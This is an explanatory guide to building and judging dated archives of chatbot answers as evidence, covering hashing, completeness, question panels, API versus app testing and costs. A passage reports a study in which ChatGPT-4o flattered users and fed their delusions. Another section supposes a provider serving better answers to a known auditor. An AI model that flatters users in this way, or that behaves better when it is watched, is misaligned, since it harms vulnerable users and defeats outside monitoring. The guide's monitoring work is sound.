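# Archives of AI Model Outputs as Evidence: How to Build Them and How to Judge Them

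## What an archive of model outputs is and what it must prove

An archive of model outputs, or output archive, is a dated collection of questions put to AI systems and their answers, kept so that others can check it later. Libraries, academics and campaign groups have begun to build these archives because companies often change their deployed AI systems, sometimes without notice, and an unsaved answer usually cannot be recovered. The collector is the person or organisation that asks the questions and keeps the archive. The provider is the company that serves the AI system, even if another company developed it.

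The need for an archive is easiest to see in a dispute. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of a person who asks ChatGPT, "Am I eligible to vote in my state's primary election?", and may well get a different answer than they would have a month before. Suppose a voter is told no in May and stays home, then in June sees the chatbot tell a friend in the same position yes. She complains, and the company replies that the system has not changed. She has no record of the May answer because she had not logged in, and it vanished when she closed the page. A reporter who takes up the story in June can ask the chatbot the same question a hundred times, but the answers will only show how the system behaves in June.

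Disputes of this kind have already started. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) presents an American nonprofit's study of chatbots before the midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting. About six weeks earlier, Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) had reported in TIME on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The lower October figure does not show that chatbots improved,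 because the two studies count different faults (the September figure includes incomplete answers). A third party with both sets of saved answers could rescore them by one rule, which is impossible from the percentages alone.

### What stands behind an answer

A good part of these disputes turns on which piece of machinery produced the answer, so some vocabulary is necessary.

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to estimate how likely each word or word fragment is to come next. To write an answer, it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and estimates again. It usually picks at random, weighted by those likelihoods, so the same model can give two different answers to the same question within a minute. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see.

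A chat product, such as ChatGPT, is the website or app through which most people use a model. It adds a system prompt, filters, often a web search and sometimes a memory of the user. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's programs send questions to the model, usually without most of these additions. Researchers tend to use the API because it is cheaper to automate. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves one named model to programs.

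Providers can point some endpoint names at an updated model without changing the name. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through one such name twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A collector who recorded only the model's name would have given the same label to two very different sets of results.

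### Why nobody can recover a past answer

Metaxa and Engler attribute the difficulty to four properties of these systems: they are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized.

Metaxa and Engler use "dynamic" to mean that the answers change even between announced updates. Some of this change comes from the random draw. A system that searches the web will also answer differently once the web pages change. The provider may also adjust the model quietly or rewrite the system prompt, and Metaxa and Engler say that providers disclose system prompt changes inconsistently. So even if the voter is right about May, there are at least four possible explanations, and the first two don't involve any action by the company.

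The answers also disappear. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, are lost when the reader closes the page, and so are ChatGPT's answers to people who have not logged in. A subscriber may have a saved history, but the provider holds it. No history includes answers to questions that nobody asked at the time, so a collector who starts in June can't extend the archive back to May. Collectors must therefore decide what to ask before anyone knows what the dispute will be about.

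"Embedded" refers to the software around the model. Separate filters screen questions and answers, and they may alter or block a question. A phone may run a smaller model than the one in the data centre. Two services that advertise the same model can therefore behave differently. API answers are weak evidence of what a voter saw on a chat website, even when the underlying model is the same, so the collector has to record which service it used for each question.

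Personalization is probably the hardest of these for an archive to handle. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of its users in 2024, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others followed. A system with such a memory may draw on a user's name, job, location, preferences and earlier chats. Collectors often use a fresh account with no history, so their records show what the system returned to that sort of account, not what a particular voter saw. In the May dispute, such an archive could support the voter's story by establishing that the chatbot was giving wrong answers to people it had no information about, but it could not prove the story.

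When a provider retires a model, outsiders can no longer rerun old questions on it. If the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the hardware can still run a saved copy. That copy lacks the system prompt, filters and search tools that surrounded the model in the product.

### Five things a sceptic can contest

Suppose the reporter can turn to a collector who was already at work in May. The collector uses a fixed set of 400 questions, called the question panel, and every week a program asks each of five systems every question 20 times. Each weekly run is called a round and produces 400 × 20 × 5 = 40,000 records. The voter's question is on the panel, and the May records contain the wrong answer. A company lawyer who wants to dismiss those records can attack them in five separate ways, and a good defence against one does very little against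 the others.

**Origin.** The lawyer can deny that the answer came from the company's system, because the collector holds only a text file, which anyone could have typed. The best remedy would be for the provider to sign every answer digitally. The provider would use a secret number, the private key, to compute a value from each answer. Anyone can check that value with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key, so a forged answer would fail the check. A signature by the collector is much less useful, since it shows only that the collector vouches for the file. Without the provider's signature, proving that the answer came from the provider's model requires evidence that the collector could not have made up alone.

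**Time.** A genuine answer may still carry a false date, because the date comes from a clock that the collector can set. The usual remedy starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a quite different hash, and with a sound formula nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. The collector can create an anchor for the May records by lodging their hash with an outside party in May. Anyone who later receives the files can compute the hash again and, if it matches, see that these exact records existed by that date, though they may be older. To establish when the records existed, the collector mostly needs to choose anchors that a hostile reader will accept.

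**Integrity.** The lawyer may accept that some record existed in May but argue that someone has edited it since. The hash can also show whether this happened, provided that it was stored where the collector could not change it. Otherwise, a collector who edits the file can replace the hash with one computed from the edited version. A hash only shows whether a file has changed since it was hashed, so it can't reveal that a clean-up script had already mangled an answer. Careful collectors therefore save the raw capture, which is the request and response exactly as sent and received, before any cleaning or scoring. The remaining evidence of integrity is the chain of custody, an account of who held a record, when, and what they did to it.

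**Completeness.** Suppose the chatbot answered the voter's question correctly 18 times out of 20, and the collector kept only the other two answers. Both records are genuine, correctly dated and unaltered, but together they suggest that the chatbot never answers correctly. Records can also be left out by accident. In the study by Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of the Spanish-language responses to voting questions were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A collector whose program discarded errors and blanks as failed queries would have lost part of that finding without noticing. To show that nothing was left out, the collector has to commit in advance to which records the archive should contain, in this case 40,000 a week, and then account for every gap.

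Finally, the May and June answers may differ by chance. If a chatbot answers correctly with probability *p* each time, and the askings are independent, then two askings give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.9 this is 0.18, so an unchanged system would appear to have changed in nearly one comparison out of five. Some measured rates are lower. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and also found that answers from the same version differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Those rates are still high enough to produce a false alarm somewhere on a panel of 400 questions.

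Collectors can better distinguish real changes from chance by asking each prompt repeatedly. Metaxa and Engler found in preliminary research that collectors need to ask a prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. A fall from 18 correct answers in 20 to six would very rarely happen by chance, but a fall from 18 to 15 might, especially when the collector compares 2,000 pairs of question and system every week and some will drop by chance. Collectors can use statistical tests for change to decide which drops to treat as real. Even a change that passes these tests may have come from the web pages the chatbot reads, so finding the cause takes separate work.

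### Who keeps such records now

The Internet Archive, the San Francisco nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, probably has the strongest claim to independence among collectors. Gold, in *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved*, reported for CNN in November 2025 that its staff were writing hundreds of questions a day based on the news and recording both the questions and the chatbots' answers. They also save the AI summaries in Google's search results. By July 2026 the library had a project called Ask Me Twice, which Graham (2026), the director of the Wayback Machine, describes in a session description titled *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)*. The project sends scheduled questions to many chatbots around the world, some in exchanges of several turns, and records the results in the Wayback Machine for researchers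 and journalists. Graham calls it a work in progress.

The library has no obvious stake in whether a given chatbot got worse, and it keeps copies of its holdings in several parts of the world. Both would help in a dispute. Questions based on each day's news show what a chatbot said about an event that week, but a comparison over time requires asking the same question again later. The project's name and schedules suggest that it repeats questions, and its value as evidence of change will depend on how much of the question set stays fixed.

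Other collectors plan around one subject. Innovating for the Public Good took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and by late October 2026 it had analysed 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. Over the whole period, 6% of the answers' citations were to social media and 4.6% were to campaign websites. In October alone, however, the answers cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. A survey run only in October would have made this new pattern look normal.

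Among academic monitors, AI Watchman asks weekly about hundreds of social topics, and another project found shifts in answers about the 2024 US presidential election over four months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a much narrower but denser record, built from hourly queries to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, with over 1.7 million responses. Each query collects only the probabilities that the model assigns to a single token (a word or word fragment), not a full answer. These queries are cheap enough to run every hour and can date a change closely, but the record would not include the wording of the May answer that the voter needs.

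These are all planned archives, in which the collector chooses the questions and the timing. Others came about by accident. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported that a researcher had found more than 130,000 conversations on the Internet Archive's site. They were there because users had turned on a sharing setting, some perhaps without understanding how it affected their privacy. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made a dataset from the same kind of material. They searched the Wayback Machine for the web addresses of shared chats, opened each page with an automated browser and extracted 142,808 conversations from five platforms.

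A shared chat is better evidence of origin and date than a screenshot. The page comes from the provider's own website, and if the Wayback Machine saved a copy, a third party can attest to when it was saved. However, Yan and colleagues found that only ChatGPT and Grok timestamp each turn of the conversation, and they list ChatGPT as also giving the model version. They rightly removed names, phone numbers and other personal details from the text, so their dataset no longer matches the original pages exactly. Shared chats also can't provide a complete record, because people share the ones they find funny, useful or outrageous.

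Logs of volunteers' chats avoid some of that selection. WildChat holds about a million conversations from people who got free use of ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep the logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million more, with 25 models. These logs are good evidence of how people use chatbots but poor evidence of whether a chatbot changed, because users' questions change too. In WildChat, the share of conversations that sought information fell from 22.7% to 11.3% over the period that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examines. If the answers in such a log get shorter or more cautious, the reason may be that users are asking different questions. Posts about chatbots are even less direct evidence. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses a Reddit forum to follow the effects that users report, and explicitly distinguishes this from studies that prompt a model repeatedly and compare its answers.

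Providers' internal logs are potentially the best record, since a provider can store the exact model version, system prompt and filter decisions behind each answer. But unless a law or court order requires otherwise, the company whose conduct is in dispute decides what to keep and what to show outsiders. Metaxa and Engler compare AI providers to social media companies, whose cooperation with outside researchers they call intermittent and half-hearted. Internal logs also contain only what users happened to ask, in their own words and with their own histories attached, so they may not include a clean repeat of any question. Where an outside collector has also kept records, each set can be used to check the other. A collector who saved the exact time of a query, along with any identifier the provider returned with the answer, can ask the company for its own entry for that query. If the company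 refuses, the collector can at least point to the specific entry it refused to produce.

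## Choosing the questions, the systems and the schedule

Collectors have to choose their questions before they know what anyone will dispute, but they can decide in advance what kind of claim the archive should support. The voter in the May dispute might claim that the chatbot was telling visitors to its website that they couldn't vote. To support that, she needs answers from that website, collected without logging in, to questions worded as a voter might word them. If she claims instead that the company changed its model between May and June, answers from the API are better evidence because the collector can control the settings and switch off web search, though these answers reveal much less about what visitors saw. Few collectors have the resources to do both thoroughly, so it helps to write down the intended claim first.

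### Fixed questions and built-in controls

Investigators looking for faults usually adapt their questions, pressing wherever an answer looks weak. This finds more faults than a fixed list does, but it spoils comparisons over time because the questions change from month to month. The protocol in Omena's *Longitudinal Prompt Methods* combines the two approaches. It began on 3 December 2024 with a request that ChatGPT define generative AI, and between February and April 2025 Omena added follow-ups, mostly about how ChatGPT finds its web sources. The opening question gives a series of about six months, but the follow-ups added on 17 April cover only the last two. One follow-up also tells ChatGPT that the user has been asking the same questions for months, which may affect the answers after it. For evidence of change, the core of the panel should stay fixed, and the collector can keep new questions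 in a supplement and analyse them separately.

A fixed panel does not by itself show why an answer changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) is the best worked example of a panel that helps with this. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each one plainly and in 21 variations, each with an added phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 prompts. They added 32 questions unrelated to elections. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, their program put most of these to 12 models almost every day. Eight of the models were offline, meaning that they could not read the web. Perplexity's model had its own web access, and the researchers made the other three by connecting offline models to Google Search.

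They sorted the questions by what could make the answers change:

- **Endogenous questions** (158) have answers that the campaign should not affect, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. If these answers move, the model itself has probably changed.
- **Exogenous questions** (415) have answers that events could affect, such as how a given state will vote. These may move because of the news or because of the model.
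- **Baseline questions** (32) come from standard tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine. They have known right answers and should move only when the whole system changes.

If the answers to the election questions change while the baseline answers don't, the provider may have adjusted how the model handles elections. If all the answers change at once, a general update or a fault in the collector's program is more likely. The offline models add another control, since news can't reach them unless the provider updates them.

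To compare thousands of free-form answers, Cen and colleagues used a small language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured the cosine distance, 1 − (**u** · **v**)/(‖**u**‖‖**v**‖), between the embedding **u** of each day's answer and the average embedding **v** of the same model's answers to the same question over the whole study. This distance is 0 when **u** and **v** point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A jump in the distance shows that the answers changed, but not whether they became more or less accurate.

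They found both gradual drifts and abrupt, lasting steps. The easiest step to explain came on 2 October 2024, when OpenAI pointed the name GPT-4o at a newer version of the model. Only the GPT-4o series changed, as expected. Steps on 3 and 24 September have no known cause. The 3 September step appeared in several Claude and GPT models, but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro, and was prominent in election predictions but not in questions about the election process. The differences in wording were small. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict vote shares by gender both before and after that date, but afterwards it tended to open with an apology.

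The outputs of models from two competing companies shifted on the same day, which is a little suspicious. Cen and colleagues had pinned Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a dated version, so a routine update shouldn't have reached it. They also switched to a different Perplexity endpoint on 3 September, so they may have edited their query program that day. They leave the cause open, and nothing proves that their program was responsible, but a company's lawyer would certainly ask whether it was. A collector should log every edit to the query program with its date.

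The step change on 24 September shows that the controls can mislead. The offline version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answers to exogenous questions but not to endogenous ones. Someone with only those two sets of questions would have wrongly attributed the change to the news, which an offline model cannot read.

For the running example, a reasonable split of the 400 questions is 240 endogenous, 120 exogenous and 40 baseline. The baseline questions, which nobody is likely to argue about, then produce 4,000 of the 40,000 weekly records. The voter's question counts as endogenous unless her state changes its rules.

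### Wording

A chatbot can't tell the voter whether they may vote in "my state's primary election" without knowing the state, so it must ask, guess from the connection's location or give a general answer. If the collector writes the state's name into the question, the location matters less and the answer is easier to mark as right or wrong, but the original wording is closer to what people type. For the few questions that matter most, the panel can include both versions.

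Each question should also be asked in its own conversation. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions and 15 proposed reforms, twice a day for 30 days. Each prompt contained a whole list, and the order of the items changed daily. On a scale from −5 to +5, a chatbot's scores for the actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Vasilyev thinks the new order is the most likely reason, but the design cannot fully separate the effect of the order from that of the date. Cen and colleagues avoided the problem by sending every question on its own.

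### AI Watchman

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI Watchman, which asks models to repeat Wikipedia pages rather than answer questions. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored in China. They gathered 3,121 Wikipedia pages for these 421 topics and pinned each page to one revision, so that later edits could not alter the test. The program sent each model "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page, and counted a refusal if the reply was an error code or contained a listed phrase such as "I can't repeat".

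The method's big advantage for an archive is that everyone knows what the right answer looks like. But hardly anyone uses a chatbot this way, and a model that won't repeat a long article about abortion might still answer a short question about it.

A round took about ten days, so the researchers ran one every two weeks. From July to September 2025, refusal rates averaged 1.2% for GPT-5, 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 2.5% for DeepSeek in English and 2.7% for DeepSeek in Chinese. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on the topics censored in China.

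The researchers also translated every page into Chinese so that both versions had the same content, and DeepSeek refused on somewhat different topics in each language. In an early test about Taiwan, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian. A collector therefore can't assume that a result in one language holds in another. Adding a second language for the whole panel would double the running example to 80,000 records a week, so it makes more sense to translate only the questions where a difference would do the most harm, such as those about voting.

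Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, AI Watchman recorded a rise in GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image from 20% to 60%, during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. GPT-5's rate did not rise. In the round dated 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion pills at the time. OpenAI had not announced a change to its abortion policy, and Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reason.

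The percentages are based on small counts. Each topic had at most ten pages, and the rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from two of them, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The dates are also imprecise, because AI Watchman labels each answer with the day its batch finished. GPT-5's abortion answers were complete by 2 September, the day before the Texas bill passed, so the final vote can't have caused the rise, though the debate might have.

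### How an instrument can mislead

In the first GPT-4.1 round, 103 of the 166 refusals included the length of the text as a reason. GPT-4.1 had repeated hundreds of longer pages, so this may not be the real reason. For results from 15 August 2025 onwards, the researchers cut refused texts to their first 19,000 characters and tried again. If all 103 pages had gone through on the second try, the count would have fallen from 166 to 63 without any change in the model. Some shortened texts still did not go through, and the researchers counted them as refusals.

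The new rule began partway through the project, but it doesn't explain the rises on Israel and abortion. The researchers list three rounds each for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the earliest dated 15 August, so the same rule applied before and after both rises. GPT-5's stated reasons for refusing the two abortion pages also concerned medical and procedural details, not length. Length could still have contributed to the Israel result, because it accounted for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals even after the retries, and Dai and colleagues don't break down the Israel refusals by reason.

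Length matters far more to another AI Watchman finding, that GPT-5's lower refusal rate confirms OpenAI's statement that the model refuses less. Only 5.2% of GPT-5's refusals cited length, a much smaller share than GPT-4.1's. If those shares hold for the average refusal rates, excluding length refusals lowers GPT-4.1's rate from 3.9% to about 1.2% and GPT-5's from 1.2% to about 1.1%. Almost the whole difference between the models would then come from how they handle long texts. AI Watchman's chart approximating ChatGPT has a similar problem. It uses GPT-4.1 for July and GPT-5 from August, so the fall in refusals it shows reflects both a new model and a new rule for long pages.

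Incomplete rounds are a more serious threat to the Israel result. A full round has 3,774 items, because some pages serve several topics, but GPT-4.1's round of 18 August covered only 2,650. If some of the Israel pages were missing, the 20% and the 60% may describe different sets of pages. In DeepSeek's English series, the refusal rate rose from 2.54% on 14 August to 4.66% on 29 August, when only 1,480 items had been collected. That jump almost certainly reflects which pages had been finished, because DeepSeek was otherwise very steady, with just seven pages that it sometimes refused and sometimes repeated. A fairer test of the Israel rise would use only pages present in both rounds, or start from the complete round of 26 August. GPT-5's abortion result is safer, since its first round was complete.

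AI Watchman also asked about each page only once per round. After the rise in abortion refusals, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 four of the pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and silently failed to repeat the text the other 12 times, which the program doesn't count as refusals. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. These reruns are good evidence of how GPT-4.1 behaved in September, but there are no repeats from August to compare them with, so the size of the change remains uncertain.

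### Changing the protocol without breaking the series

Every long-running archive will have to change its method at some point. Models get new names, providers alter their formats, and some questions turn out to be badly written. The safest way to make a change is to run the old and new protocols on the same systems in the same weeks, for several rounds. Any consistent gap between the two sets of results then comes from the protocol.

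Suppose that in four overlapping rounds the old protocol gives a refusal rate of about 5% and the new one about 3%. If the new protocol later gives 6%, the collector can estimate that the old one would have given about 8% and compare that figure with results from earlier years. This estimate assumes that the gap stays at two percentage points. A new model could easily change the gap, so it is sensible to keep a small part of the panel on the old protocol permanently.

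AI Watchman's retry rule almost runs the old and new methods side by side, though unintentionally. The program still sends the full text first and shortens it only after a refusal. If the collector keeps the first reply, they can count refusals under both the old rule and the new one for every round. They can apply any new scoring rule to the raw captures in this way. But when the question itself changes, the collector has to ask both versions for a while, because they can't go back and ask the other version in past rounds.

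Adding questions or models is easier than replacing them. When Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Cen and colleagues added questions about Kamala Harris and kept those about Biden, so none of their series was interrupted. A new model can also run alongside the old one while both are available, which may not be long. AI Watchman was querying GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the same weeks, which showed that the Israel rise affected only one of them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 4.3 in July 2026 with Grok 3 in February. Nobody could query Grok 3 by the time of the study, so the comparison was possible only because the author already had the February conversations.

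### API or app

API results may not match what people saw in the app, even when the provider presents the two as equivalent. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 scenarios in which a user slides into delusion or conspiracy thinking. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. The researchers ran every scenario with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. They used the API endpoints that OpenAI's documentation describes as matching the website.

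ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. Its score for harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or feeding the delusion, was nearly twice as high through the API, and the website version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, but the difference was smaller. The sample is small, and because the simulated user reacted to each reply, a minor early difference can make two conversations diverge. Still, the reversal means that a collector can't apply a standard correction to API results to work out what app users saw.

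Choosing the right endpoint removes one source of error. OpenAI publishes a list that matches its ChatGPT models with its API models. For example, the GPT-6 option in ChatGPT corresponds to GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Pro to GPT-6 Astra. Researchers still cannot access the app's system prompt, filters and other components. Kirgis and colleagues say that ChatGPT can also route sensitive conversations to a different model, and that researchers cannot use a program to test this at scale.

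Collecting from apps has its own problems. Cen and colleagues left apps out because of limits on the number of questions, and because they saw no easy way to stop earlier chats from influencing later ones except to keep opening new accounts. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy every message by hand. Vasilyev's 30-day app series used only 600 prompts but still caught three changes in the services. In one, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its app, and the most visible sign of the move was a renamed privacy option. From that day, the comments explaining the scores were three to four times as long, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell by about one point out of five.

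The best arrangement is probably a large API panel with a small app sample. Asking 20 of the 400 questions five times a week in each of five apps produces 500 answers a week, which takes a little over eight hours at a minute each. The collector should count these separately from the 40,000 API records. The API series can show when something changed, and the app sample can show whether users saw the same behaviour.

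### Accounts, location, memory and search

Each of these settings can change an answer, so the collector should use one standard condition for the whole panel and vary one setting at a time on a small part of the panel. Varying everything at once quickly multiplies the number of records. Using all 22 of Cen and colleagues' phrasings would increase the running example from 40,000 records a week to 880,000.

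For claims about what the general public sees, a logged-out session is the natural standard if the app allows one. If it doesn't, a new account with memory switched off comes closest. Both Vasilyev and Kirgis et al. used the temporary chats that several apps offer, which keep one conversation from influencing the next. A paid account may get a different model from a free one, so the collector should choose the tier that the people the claim is about would have used.

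The collector also has to decide whether the user states an identity. Cen and colleagues found that every model they analysed changed its answers somewhat in response to phrases like "I am a Republican". In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Grok was the only system whose answers on gun control mirrored the views on abortion that the user had revealed. The standard version of each question should therefore leave identity out, and a few extra versions can test whether including it changes the answers.

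It is best to keep the location constant. When Cen and colleagues collected ordinary Google results for comparison, they picked one of five states at random for each question each day. This avoids favouring one state on average, but the results for any single question may change because the state changed. A fixed location is much easier to defend for questions about voting, where the right answer depends on the state.

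Questions are worth running both with and without web search. Answers without search isolate the model, while answers with search are closer to what most app users get. The choice of search tool also matters, because a home-made connection to Google may behave very differently from the provider's own tool. Cen and colleagues used home-made connections and, to save money, cut every answer off at 128 tokens. The search-connected models often used up that limit by restating the question. Answers cut off at that point looked alike because they had not yet addressed the question. In October, the series for GPT-4o with search shifted abruptly, possibly only because incomplete answers had become more common.

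### Whether the provider treats the collector differently

A provider that wanted to look good in an archive could recognise the collector and give it better answers. The collector would be easy to recognise because the same account sends the same 400 questions every week and begins thousands of messages with "repeat after me", which few real customers do. A lawyer for the voter might raise this possibility if the archive shows correct answers in May. The collector could also be treated differently for innocent reasons, for instance if a filter against automated traffic blocks some of its questions.

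To check whether the archive's known account gets different answers, the collector can send a random part of the panel from accounts that nobody connects with the archive, such as volunteers' accounts. These should have the same subscription, settings and location as the known account. If the known account gets the right answer 19 times out of 20 and the others get it 11 times out of 20, the difference is worth investigating. The provider's terms of service may restrict extra accounts, so the collector should read them first.

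The other check uses ordinary-looking questions. The collector writes several versions of a question in the style of a real user and publishes only one of them. A steady difference between the answers to these versions proves little, because wording alone affects answers. The evidence is much stronger if the answers agree for months and then only those to the published version improve soon after publication. Publishing the schedule in advance helps prove that no records are missing. To keep the held-back questions secret, the collector can publish only a hash of them and reveal the questions later.

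### How often to ask, and how many times

Some changes are brief. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's refusals on abortion were back to normal a week after they rose. An archive with monthly rounds would probably have missed the rise. Even a weekly round can miss a change if all of its questions go out on the same day. In Vasilyev's series, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September 2026 and normal ones on the days between. A collector who asked only on Thursdays, 17 and 24 September, would have seen nothing unusual.

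It is therefore better to spread the week's 20 requests out, at about three a day, than to send them all at once, and it costs the same. But fewer answers then come from any one day, so a change that lasts a single afternoon will be hard to tell from chance. For a few important questions, the collector can add a burst of requests each day.

Asking a question 20 times a week is within the 15 to 25 that Metaxa and Engler recommend, and arithmetic supports roughly that number. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer one time in ten, a collector who asks only once in a week has a 90% chance of missing it that week, and no statistical test can make up for having asked only once. If the answers are independent, the chance of missing it falls to 21% after asking 15 times, 12% after 20 and 7% after 25.

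Repeats are still needed when the temperature is set to zero. Temperature is an API setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. Cen and colleagues used zero for their offline models and still saw irregular variation, especially from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Setting it to zero also leaves out the rarer answers that some users would get at normal settings, so the provider's default is better for an archive meant to show what people could have received.

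### What the running example costs

Over a year, 40,000 answers a week come to 2.08 million. At 500 tokens each, the five systems together write about 1.04 billion output tokens, or 208 million per system. OpenAI lists prices for its GPT-6 models that differ by a factor of 100:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | One system for a year | Five systems at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $104 | $520 |
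| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $2,080 | $10,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $10,400 | $52,000 |

A real archive would mix providers and price levels. One system at $50, two at $10 and two at $0.50 would cost about $14,800 a year. OpenAI's $50 is the highest price in the table, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. Questions of 50 tokens each would add only about $1,040 a year, even if all five systems charged Astra's input price.

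Reasoning is the biggest risk to this budget. Many models generate a lot of reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output. If a model averages 2,000 tokens of reasoning on top of a 500-token answer, the output costs five times as much as the answer alone would. The collector can lower the reasoning setting but must then keep it there, because changing it during the collection would be another change of protocol. Web searches usually cost extra too.

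Batch processing, in which the provider accepts a large file of questions and returns the answers later, costs half as much as ordinary requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. That would cut the most expensive case from $52,000 to $26,000. But the collector loses some control over timing, as AI Watchman's loose dates show, so it should send the questions most likely to end up in a dispute as ordinary requests.

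These sums are small compared with what earlier projects paid for less repetition. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482, plus $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google, on less than four months. Dai and colleagues estimated that a year of weekly rounds on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 if each page was submitted once, and that repeats could multiply this by up to a hundred. Their pages are long, and the models have to reproduce them in full. Short questions with short answers leave much more money for repeats. An overlap, with a second protocol running on all five systems for one week, adds 20 million output tokens, which cost $1,000 at Astra's price and $200 at Sol's.

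## Recording a query and its answer

One week of the running example produces 40,000 answers, and each needs a record that a stranger can interpret years later. Web archivists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, and a collector can borrow most of their tools. But chatbots differ from web pages in several ways that affect what to record, and web archives have some known faults that a new archive can avoid.

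### How a web archive captures a page

Web archives gather most of their pages with programs called crawlers. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The crawler starts with a list of web addresses and requests the page at one of them. It saves the response, adds any new addresses on the page to its list and moves on to the next address.

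The crawler communicates with websites through HTTP, the protocol that browsers also use. Its request contains an address and headers, which are short labelled lines that give details such as the preferred language. The website responds with a status code (200 for success, 404 for a missing page), its own headers and a body that holds the content. Loading one page usually takes many requests, because the first body contains links to other files that the browser must fetch, such as images and scripts (small programs that run in the reader's browser). In 2022 the median desktop page took 76 requests.

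Most crawlers write these exchanges to a WARC (Web ARChive) file. WARC extends an older format that the Internet Archive had used since 1996, and *WARC Implementation Guidelines 1.0* (Oury, 2009) lists the need to save request headers among the reasons for the extension. A WARC file is a series of records placed end to end. Each record has a header that gives its date, type and length, and the eight types include "request", "response", "metadata" and "conversion" (Library of Congress, *Sustainability of Digital Formats*). The software documentation on pkg.go.dev defines the date as the moment capture began, so a collector who wants to know how long an answer took must save the end time separately.

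When someone opens an archived page, replay software turns the records back into a page the browser can display. It rewrites the links so the browser fetches each image from the archive instead of the original site. If the archive holds several copies of an image, the software normally picks the one closest in date to the page.

### What is different about chatbots

An API query is in some ways easier to archive than a web page. A program sends one HTTP request and gets one response, with the answer as text in the body. There are no images to lose, and a WARC file can hold the whole exchange unchanged.

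A web archive files each page under its address and date, but an address is much less useful for finding answers collected through an API. The address is the endpoint and the question is in the body of the request, so if each of the five systems has one endpoint, a search by address will return 8,000 records a week for each. The collector needs a separate index by question, system and round. Crawlers also can't discover answers by following links, because an answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. Shared chats are an exception, since each has its own address.

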